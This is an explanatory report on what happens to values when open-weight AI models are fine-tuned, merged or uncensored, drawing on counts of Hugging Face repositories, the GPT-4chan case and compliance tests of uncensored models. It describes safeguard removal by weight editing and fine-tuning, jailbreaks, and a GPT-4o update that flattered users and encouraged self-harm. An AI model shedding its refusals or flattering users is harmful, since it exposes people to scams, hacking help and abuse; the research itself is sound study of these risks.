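# Whose values prevail when open-weight AI models are modified: the evidence from fine-tunes, merges and uncensored versions

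## Open-weight models, their modified versions and what "values" means here

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's R1. Other companies keep their parameters private and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Outsiders can retrain an open-weight model, combine it with other models, shrink it to fit a laptop or remove its refusals, and then publish the result under a new name. The result is a derivative model, and whoever changed its behaviour is its modifier. Many derivative models exist. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

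Every developer decides, on purpose or by default, what its model will refuse to do and how it will talk about disputed subjects. Anyone free to modify the model can overrule those decisions. Some see this as a route to pluralistic alignment, meaning AI that serves people with differing values, while others see it mainly as a way around safeguards. Both views depend on what happens to a model's values when someone modifies it.

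### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, a set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. The network turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights layer by layer, and predicts what text should come next. A large model has billions of weights. Its behaviour comes from all of them together, so no line in the model's file holds a rule or an opinion that a reader could find and delete.

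Training sets the weights in two main stages. During pretraining, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. Developers do much of their deliberate teaching about refusals and tone during post-training, but earlier choices matter too, since they may filter dangerous or offensive material out of the pretraining data.

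So many derivatives exist because fine-tuning a model costs far less than pretraining one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 reportedly cost about $10,000. Few people can afford to pretrain a leading model, so nearly everyone else starts from a published one. Some researchers use "base model" only for a model that has been pretrained and not yet trained further. Here it means whichever published model a modifier started from, including one that has already been through post-training.

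An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some, like Meta with Llama, attach licence conditions. Someone can therefore change how a model behaves without being able to look up which documents produced its original behaviour.

### Why a release is permanent

Developers cannot control copies of a model that other people have downloaded. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model named WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on other pages, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

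*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledged in the document it published with the gpt-oss models that it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

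Hosting sites can still delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users, though not to determined ones. A developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version keep the old flaws. Similarly, if a company changes its mind about how its model should treat some subject, it can change the next release, but anyone who preferred the earlier behaviour can go on using the earlier file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that managing misuse of open-weight models is a shared international interest because releases are irreversible and safeguards are easy to remove.

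### Ways of making a derivative

*Full fine-tuning* continues training a published model on new examples and can change all of its weights. The modifier nearly always wants different behaviour, such as better legal drafting, fluency in a neglected language, a fictional persona or fewer refusals.

*Adapters* serve the same purposes but take fewer computing resources to train. The modifier leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers that adjust the network's calculations. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that modifiers of an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion mostly retrained the full model, while modifiers of newer models such as Llama 3 overwhelmingly use adapters.

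*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into a single model, typically by averaging them (*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, 2025). It needs no new training data. People usually merge models to combine their skills, so any effect on refusals or opinions may be unplanned.

*Weight editing* alters selected weights by direct calculation, without further training on examples. It is meant to change one particular behaviour, and modifiers have used it to suppress refusals while leaving the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

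*Compression* reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. The most common form, quantization, stores each weight with less numerical precision. People who publish compressed copies generally do not intend to change the model's behaviour, so they are redistributors rather than modifiers, although rounding billions of numbers can still affect it.

*Distillation* trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The aim is usually to copy an ability, such as step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, but the student learns from everything in those outputs, including their phrasing and slant. Because distillation does not require the teacher's weights, the teacher can be a closed model, and the student's published record may not show the link.

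Public records capture only part of this variety. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four ways a model can relate to its base: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version. Weight editing and distillation have no labels of their own. The labels also don't show why a model was changed, so a model for medical note-taking and a model with its refusals trained away can both appear as fine-tunes. Modified models can be modified again, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads to models modified two or more times. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* examined one family of 143 models that traces back to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B. The model with the most family connections was the "Instruct" version, which Alibaba had already post-trained to follow instructions, so people who modify it start from a model that already contains many of the developer's choices.

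### Which safeguards travel with a download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add protections that are not in the model's weights. It can filter what users type and what the model returns, monitor for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of those who break its rules. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable the filter. OpenAI warns businesses that use gpt-oss that they may have to add safeguards themselves to match the protections of its hosted products.

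A downloaded model keeps whatever the developer trained into the weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse certain requests, and has gaps in its knowledge where the developer filtered the training data. This complicates comparisons with the company's own chatbot. If the chatbot declines a request that a downloaded copy of the same model answers, the difference may come from a filter on the company's servers rather than from any difference in the weights.

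Jailbreaks differ from modifications because they leave a model's weights unchanged. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model, open or closed, past its safeguards. The next user who writes an ordinary prompt meets the same refusals as before. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can train later versions to resist it, although Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, with one recent project collecting over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. When someone changes the weights, the new behaviour lasts, needs no special prompt and passes to everyone who downloads the modified file. An uncensored model is a derivative whose weights someone has changed to weaken or remove its trained refusals.

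Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, the practical question is how much data, computing power and skill it takes to remove a safeguard.

### An early case: GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a modified version of GPT-J, a model published by a group of independent researchers called EleutherAI. He jokingly named his version GPT-4chan. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on a published dataset of more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist and extremist content. He then ran bots on that board that used the model to post over 30,000 times without disclosing that they were bots, and he uploaded the model to Hugging Face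 for anyone to download or try in a browser.

The fine-tuning had the expected effect. A graduate student who tested the model four times with harmless tweets got a racial slur in the first trial. In the third, the model continued a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment but the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the easy ways of running it. Staff later blocked all access. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reported that people had by then downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and that several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher argued that nobody had shown a concrete instance of harm and that GPT-J itself could do anything his model could. The magazine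 replied that he had saved would-be abusers much of the work.

GPT-4chan differs from later uncensored models in that its base model, GPT-J, was a plain text predictor with no trained refusals for Kilcher to remove. The new character he gave the model came almost entirely from the training data he picked. The case is good evidence that someone with modest means can impose a character on a published model, but it doesn't show how well a developer's deliberate safeguards hold up.

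### Four things that studies call "values"

In research on language models, "values" is shorthand for regularities in a model's output, whether or not the model believes or wants anything. Studies use the word for at least four different regularities that they measure.

The most common measure is *refusal*. A tester submits unsafe requests that most developers want their models to refuse, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's car. The model's compliance rate is the share of these requests that it answers in part or in full.

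*Stated opinions* are the views a model gives when asked. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user's family disagrees about euthanasia for a comatose uncle, and the user asks the model how to weigh in. The model might reply that euthanasia can be an act of compassion. People disagree deeply about whether that is a good answer, so no developer can train a model to give an answer that everyone accepts.

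*Framing* is how a model presents contested facts when nobody has asked for its opinion, including which events it mentions or omits and whose name it uses for a territory. The climate sentence that GPT-4chan turned into a conspiracy theory is a crude example. Subtler framing is harder to detect because each sentence of an answer may be accurate while the selection of facts favours one side.

Finally, "values" can mean *preferences that show in choices*. Suppose a tester asks a model hundreds of times to divide a fixed sum between a rural clinic and a city school, changing the details each time. If the model keeps giving the clinic more, that pattern amounts to a preference, even if the model calls both causes equally worthy when asked directly.

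A modification can change one of these without changing the others. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily change its account of a border war, so its political slant can't be determined from its compliance rate. Even scores on a single measure need careful interpretation. Kilcher pointed out that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But all three models scored worse than random guessing. The Gradient suggested that fine-tuning had most likely made GPT-4chan forget some misconceptions and answer more nearly at random.

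### Three senses of "prevail"

The question of whose values prevail covers at least three separate questions, which need different evidence. The first is which version of a model people use most. The second is which values persist in modified versions, whether or not the modifier wanted them to. The third is who has final control over a running system, including the ability to change its instructions, filter its output or turn it off.

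Suppose a company publishes a model, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it to stop refusing requests. The hobbyist's version becomes more popular than the original, and a school runs it for its pupils behind a filter that blocks sexual and violent content. If use is the measure, the hobbyist's values have prevailed. But if the popular version still describes the history of a disputed region as the company's model did, the company's values have persisted in a part of the model the hobbyist may never have thought about. What pupils can actually get from the system depends on the school and its filter.

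Use is hard to measure. Download counts record copies of files, and a single copy may serve one person or a product with a million customers. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally, so the number of conversations behind each download is generally unknown. Experiments can test persistence by comparing a model before and after modification. Who has the last word depends on who operates a given copy, and in the case of GPT-4chan, several parties shared it. Kilcher switched off his bots, 4chan at one point blocked him from posting, and Hugging Face closed the model's page, but anyone who had already downloaded a copy still controlled that copy.

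## Counts of modified models and their uses

Hugging Face keeps records of the models it hosts and how often people download them. Researchers have used those records to count derivative models, trace their ancestry and identify uncensored ones. The counts are good evidence of what modifiers publish and which accounts spread it. They are weaker evidence of how many people use modified models, and even weaker evidence of what people use them for.

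### The hub as a whole

Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models during 2025. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* put the growth at over 100,000 models a month. Most downloads are of models that don't generate text and so can't refuse a request in words. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, and its annotators labelled 2,875 of the most popular models, which make up about half of all downloads. Within that group, about a third of downloads were of models that turn text into numbers for search and classification. Text generators accounted for 22% and image generators for 19%.

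None of the hub-wide studies classifies derivatives by their makers' purpose, but the records give some indication. In the data behind *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, had 18 direct derivatives, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tunes. Much of the activity therefore seems to be teaching image generators new styles and making language models small enough to run on ordinary computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes over 22% of recent downloads to three organisations that mainly convert models into more convenient formats.

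The same study measured how concentrated downloads are among developers by squaring each developer's share and adding up the squares, so a monopoly would score 1 and many small developers would score close to 0. Concentration fell steeply as hobbyists took up image generators in 2023 and 2024, then began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for 14% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, those from companies fell from 69% of downloads in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while those from individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

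Download shares depend on who gets credit for a derivative. A download of a hobbyist's fine-tune of Llama could count for the hobbyist or for Meta. For some of its charts, *Economies of Open Intelligence* follows the chain of recorded parents back to the first model and credits that model's developer. If a merge has several parents, only the first one listed gets credit. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost most of their share even by this method, which favours original developers. But neither method measures how much of the original model's behaviour the derivative kept, so download shares can't show whose values people are getting.

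A developer's licence terms do not always carry over to modified models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's terms, which forbid pornographic uses. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences with no such conditions. The researchers suggest that pressure to be open affects modifiers more than fear of being sued.

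They also found that two fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other more than either resembles its parent. They compared labels such as licence, language and task and did not run the models, so this is not evidence about inherited values. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives carry wording that indicates software wrote the description. This makes uncensored models harder to count, because descriptions are the main evidence available.

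### Three ways of finding uncensored models

Researchers look for signs of modification in names, tags, descriptions and recorded links between models, because nobody has the computing resources to download every language model on the hub and check what it refuses.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak" and kept the models that generate text. As of 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that store a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. These were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site, though their share of text-generating models alone would be higher. They had 43.1 million tracked downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single mainstream model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from twenty accounts made up 85.8% of the uncensored models' downloads.

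The keyword list also included "roleplay" and "role-play". Some role-play models are built for sexual or violent scenes that the base model would refuse, but others just stay in character better. A model fine-tuned to play a wizard in a fantasy game could be counted even if it refused everything its base model refused. The count could also omit a model whose refusals had been removed if its name was uninformative.

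In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to identify uncensored models that aren't labelled as such by tracing their links to other models and datasets. A model is probably uncensored if its page records training on a dataset known to contain toxic material, even if the page doesn't mention refusals. They started with 1,218 models described as uncensored and 1,218 whose developers described safety training, and also labelled 171 datasets. They then built a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, linking any two where one was made from the other, and trained a classifier to label each model based on its description and its neighbours in the network. The classifier labelled 11,598 of the models uncensored.

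This method was right on 99% of the labelled models, against 74% for keyword matching, which is useful evidence that keyword counts contain many errors. The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels it was tested against came from what people had written about their models. Lin and colleagues also ran a sample of models and judged all 84 that their method had classified as uncensored to be uncensored in practice.

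Their definition is much broader than the one used here because it includes models that never had safeguards, such as GPT-J, the plain text predictor behind GPT-4chan, and the original Mistral 7B. Including these models greatly raises the download total. An average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, of which the ten most popular models account for roughly 85 million. Seven of those ten are original releases from EleutherAI and the French company Mistral AI, so people who downloaded them were not choosing a modifier's values over a developer's.

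The most recent large count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company combined keyword searches in English, Chinese and Japanese with a full search of 15 prolific accounts, and collected 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as false matches, which left 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for training models to misbehave. GPT-5 made a single pass and no person checked a sample of its decisions, so the error rate is unknown.

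### Why published totals differ

WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, put the number of models with refusals removed by weight editing at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. In the Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report, the maker of one popular tool for removing refusals said people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

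| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, including those that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models matching keywords for safety removal or role-play | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as weight-edited to remove refusals | Over 6,000 |
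| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool, by its maker's account | Over 3,500 |

The totals differ mostly because they count different things. Compressed copies make the biggest difference, accounting for 66% of the repositories in the 10a Labs data and 75% of the models found by Lin and colleagues. A headline figure of 12,000 uncensored models therefore consists mainly of the same few thousand models in different file formats. The 10a Labs count includes about 3,500 distinct modified models, or 4,000 with merges.

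Counts also depend on when they were made, since the number of new models has risen quickly, and some confusion comes from careless retelling. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts receive 60.6% of downloads, but the paper's abstract gives this as the share of the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts. 10a Labs, citing an earlier version of the paper, says the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the models rather than downloads.

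On a rough comparison, uncensored versions make up about 11% of Llama derivatives but only 2 or 3% of Qwen derivatives. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from summer 2026 that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Percentages from 10a Labs imply about 3,800 uncensored repositories based on Qwen and 3,700 based on Llama. The two counts come from different months and use different labels, so the exact percentages are much less certain than the contrast between the families.

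### Modifiers and redistributors

The people who remove refusals from models and the people who redistribute the modified models are mostly different. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 modifiers (which it calls producers) and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the modifiers also redistributed models. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take models from public pages, and some convert whatever models their users request. The busiest account has a public request system with about 3,000 discussions.

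Most modifiers (61%) have published only one uncensored model, while three accounts are responsible for 52% of the redistributed copies. One of those accounts picked out models with uncensoring keywords in their names or descriptions. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, 364 of them uncensored, which shows that someone can help spread uncensored models without having any particular view about refusals.

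There were about 2.4 copies for each original on average, but one modifier's 192 models accounted for roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that modifier, the average falls to just below two. 10a Labs does not report how many originals had no copies, and those are the ones that could disappear if their makers' pages were taken down.

Each copy is a complete model, so taking down one page leaves the others working, as with WizardLM 2. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also spread to five other hosting platforms.

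After 10a Labs finished collecting data, one of the three leading redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that these models persist elsewhere as further copies. That is likely for popular models, but the company does not report how many of the 936 it could still find. It also argues that action against a few redistributors would affect availability more than action against the same number of modifiers. This follows from how concentrated redistribution is at any given moment, but another account could take over the work, since much of it is semi-automated.

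It is harder to establish how much people rely on the copies. In Sokhansanj's data, 47.5% of repositories were labelled as compressed, but these received only 10.1% of tracked downloads. The download share is probably too low, because the account that 10a Labs names as the largest publisher of compressed copies received 21.5% of all downloads in the same data. Sokhansanj treated models without a compression label as uncompressed, which could have put many compressed copies in the wrong group.

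### Automation and the choice of base model

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of how language models operate internally. Then a programmer released a free tool that automated the process. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. About 44% of all the originals in the study came from that later period. The number of modifiers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. The tool's maker told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

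Automation probably does not explain the whole increase. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or around 180 a month at the later rate. That leaves over 150 a month made in other ways, well above the earlier average of 89. Part of this gap may reflect growth that was already under way, since the earlier average includes the quiet months of early 2024. The split is approximate because 21% of originals have no information about how they were made.

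Modifiers also shifted toward models of Chinese origin, which were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has moved between 43% and 51%, close to parity with Western models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the Chinese-origin repositories. In a separate count, Sokhansanj also found that Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose, from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

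10a Labs attributes the shift to which models were available and popular, and its data on individual modifiers support this. The most prolific modifier of Chinese models takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two other leading modifiers take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. If modifiers had come to prefer Chinese models for political reasons, the change would probably have been more uniform. Qwen derivatives in general also grew by 180 to 210 new repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026, which suggests that people who remove refusals choose base models much as everyone else does.

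### Stated purposes and applications

Many people who modify models say what they intend them for. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of their 11,598 models for stated functions, and many models had more than one. The largest category was general uncensored content at 44%, followed by erotic role-play at 30% and erotic storytelling at 20%. Smaller categories included unrestricted coding at 7%, offensive cybersecurity at 4% and hateful speech at 2%. These are advertised purposes, and people may use a general model for any of them.

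10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each, and sexual role-play and fiction about 6%. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

One family of uncensored models is used in 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, because the family is in the standard library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. The growth in applications also began in mid-2025, several months before automation multiplied the supply of models. 10a Labs concludes that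 developers respond more to ease of installation than to the number of models available. The timing is consistent with this, but the company did not compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models, which may have grown just as fast. If the explanation is right, whoever selects the models for a convenient library has considerable influence over which modifier's choices reach users.

10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits missing safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous and none as benign. Lin and colleagues had two people read through an earlier, smaller set of 229 GitHub applications and judged most to be local chat services with benign purposes. They considered only 14 (6%) malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling.

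Differences in the samples may explain part of the gap, but the categories matter at least as much. An uncensored program for summarising documents is ambiguous if projects are classified by whether someone could misuse them, but benign if they are classified by what the developer intended. Neither percentage measures crime, and most of the projects are obscure. The 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each.

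The developer of a plainly malicious application usually adds the harmful purpose after choosing a model. 10a Labs describes one person who built two hacking tools on an uncensored model that someone else had made for general use. That person made the tools harmful through their instructions, design and connections to other software, without changing the model's weights any further.

### Companies that sell unrestricted models

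Businesses also sell services built on uncensored models. Lin and colleagues started with 853 websites that advertised uncensored services and confirmed that 52 ran on models they classed as uncensored. Erotic role-play was the most common service, on 37 of the sites, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also offered ordinary models with safeguards. Nearly half were using a model commercially even though its licence forbade that, so these companies were ignoring the terms set by the people who had removed the developer's refusals.

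Customers may not know which model they are getting. One erotic role-play service, with more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 a month, had renamed two uncensored models so that users could not see where they came from. Some of the role-play prompts its users shared reportedly involved child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users disguised theirs to get around the ban.

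Venice.ai operates on a larger scale, selling access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 10a Labs, it also commissioned the creator of a well-known family of uncensored models to make a version of a Mistral model. Volunteers repackaged the published version 73 times, through the same accounts that distribute hobbyists' work, and 77 GitHub projects use either that version or Venice's service.

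Another company, Abliteration.ai, sells models that carry out cybersecurity tasks that mainstream systems refuse. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from September, describes a new model that the company based on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released with open weights a month earlier. The company's models still do not produce sexual content involving children or text about self-harm, so an "unrestricted" service can have restrictions that the seller chooses.

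Critics object mainly to the lack of oversight. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said Abliteration.ai was commercialising dangerous capabilities without any regulation. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* notes that customers can add their own moderation but that the company had no robust identity checks. Some security firms valued the product for simulating attacks on their clients, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models themselves.

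Such sellers seem to be a small part of the market for AI services. In October 2025 Sokhansanj looked through the 529 models available on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, and found one uncensored model. Most people who want an uncensored model apparently download it and run it themselves.

### From downloads to users, and from users to harm

One download may serve many people, but download counts can also overstate the number of users. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face's public figures may count the same person again when they set up a new computer or rent a new server. The figures were also missing for 837 of the 8,608 repositories. Automated software further inflates the counts by repeatedly downloading old models without anyone using them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reduced these problems by using internal records that count each user at most once per model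 per day and by ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. No one has published a similarly cleaned count for uncensored models alone.

Direct evidence about users is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that several people on X said they had made pornography with modified models. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a refusal-removal tool to another member who wanted help with scam calls. The report also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. These accounts don't show how common each use is.

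Lin and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence in three underground forums. They found 32 posts that referred to uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and the other 12 included practical advice for other users. This confirms that some criminals are interested in these models, but 32 is small compared with the thousands of models available, and a forum search can't detect people who use a model without mentioning it.

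Even when someone uses an uncensored model for a crime, it may not help them much. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute put 14 language models through 20,000 evaluations of their usefulness for fraud, based on romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. The institute rated uncensored open-weight models as riskier than closed models with guardrails, but found that the models gave little practical help and posed about the same risk as a basic internet search. The tests covered only models that write text, not AI agents, which can use other software and carry out parts of a task themselves.

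## Tests of what uncensored models will answer

Counts of uncensored models rely mostly on what people write about them. Someone has to run a model to find out whether it answers requests that its base model refuses. Two studies have done this with samples of published models, and both found a large difference. Newer studies look at what else changes when a modifier removes refusals, and they suggest that much, but not all, of a model's outlook stays the same.

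### Sokhansanj's test

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models he had found by keyword search, with five original models as controls. His selection script favoured larger and more recent models within each family. The names of 15 of the 20 indicate weight editing, in some cases combined with further fine-tuning.

Each model received 50 unsafe requests. DeepSeek's R1 drafted them, and Sokhansanj edited them and sorted them by type of harm and legal relevance. Some would be unacceptable almost anywhere, such as a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Others concerned practices that the EU's AI Act restricts, such as hiding a diagnostic system's error rate from patients, or content that Chinese rules restrict, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Sokhansanj avoided the standard safety tests because the people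 who modified the models might have used the same questions to uncensor them. All but three of the requests were plain, with no attempt at a jailbreak.

OpenAI's GPT-5 classified the answers, with refusals, errors and nonsense all counted as non-compliance. To check its classifications, Sokhansanj labelled 300 randomly chosen answers himself. GPT-5 matched his labels on whether a model had complied in 99.7% of cases, compared with 68.3% for the weakest of the five AI models he tested as judges. The 99.7% figure is probably slightly too high, because he used the same 300 answers to choose the judge and no second person labelled them.

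In the journal version, the modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests and the controls with 19.2%. The figures in an earlier preprint were 74.1% and 18.8%.

### How large the difference is

The gap between the two averages is 60.8 percentage points. The standard deviation of compliance was 11.4 points among the modified models and 12.0 among the controls. If each model counts as one observation, the standard error of the gap is √(11.4²/20 + 12.0²/5), or about 5.9 points. With so few models, that gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46 to 75 points, and most of the uncertainty comes from having only five controls. A model that refuses one request is likely to refuse similar ones, so treating all 1,250 answers as independent observations would understate the standard error, at about 3 points.

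Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent random draws from all uncensored models. They were not drawn at random, and they are not independent, since at least ten of the 20 derive from Qwen models. Most of the modified models had no matching control, so differences between base models could account for part of the gap. One person selected the 50 requests, which were the same for every model.

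The true difference is still unlikely to be small, because a separate test with other models and requests also found a large one. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the requests and the others 23.1%. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 227 common refusal phrases. This method misses refusals in unusual wording and counts answers that begin with an apology as refusals. They also had GPT-4o rate each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.24 for the uncensored models and 1.94 for the others.

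### Where the results were uneven

Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including scams, rose from almost nothing in the controls to more than 75% in the modified models. It rose least for requests for biased or stereotyping content. Lin and colleagues similarly found that uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware but only 53% of those for hateful or violent content. The lowest figure was 40%, for adult content, which is surprising because many modifiers advertise erotic role-play.

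Sokhansanj suggests that people who assemble training data for uncensored models don't make bias a priority. This may be true of fine-tuned models, but most of his sample was weight-edited. Alternatively, some models may have disputed the premise of a request. A model asked to explain why women make worse leaders can reply that they don't, which is neither a refusal nor the answer requested. If that happened often, part of the apparent resistance came from opinions that the modification hadn't removed.

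Size made no systematic difference to compliance. One model with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones, and a compressed model came second. The most compliant model was a merge, which answered nearly every request in full and refused less often than one of the models that went into it. One of the controls, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained on the outputs of R1, complied with 39% of requests before anyone had uncensored it. The other four controls averaged about 14%.

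Models derived from stricter originals were not always stricter themselves. The unmodified Qwen models refused more than the unmodified Llama model, but several Qwen derivatives were near the top of the ranking and the Llama derivatives were near the bottom.

Sokhansanj also compared the modified models by country of origin. Derivatives of Western models complied more with requests specific to China than with those specific to the EU. Derivatives of DeepSeek models did the opposite, complying with 74% of the China requests and 80% of the EU requests, while Qwen derivatives showed no such difference. He infers that safety training is more deeply embedded on subjects that concern EU regulators. A simpler explanation for the Western models is that their developers had little reason to train them to refuse requests such as one for a poem about Taiwan. The sorting of requests by region is also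 imperfect, since one of those classed as specific to China asked for help hacking into a government database, which is a crime in most countries.

Each origin is represented by very few models. Judging by their names, one model represents the Chinese GLM family and two represent DeepSeek, both of them Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained. With so few models, a handful of answers could produce a six-point gap.

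### What a compliance rate leaves out

A compliance rate does not distinguish a blunt answer from a grudging one. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) defines four behaviours: refusing a task, adding a disclaimer, moralising about the people involved, and softening explicit details. A model that never refuses could still do the other three, so an uncensored model may keep much of the manner its developer trained into it. These behaviours are harder to score than refusals. The AI judges in that study agreed almost perfectly about refusals but less well about disclaimers.

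*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured the toxicity of answers that fine-tuned Mistral and Llama models gave to harmful requests. Some answers were very toxic and others were not, and one model gave noticeably different answers to the same request on different runs.

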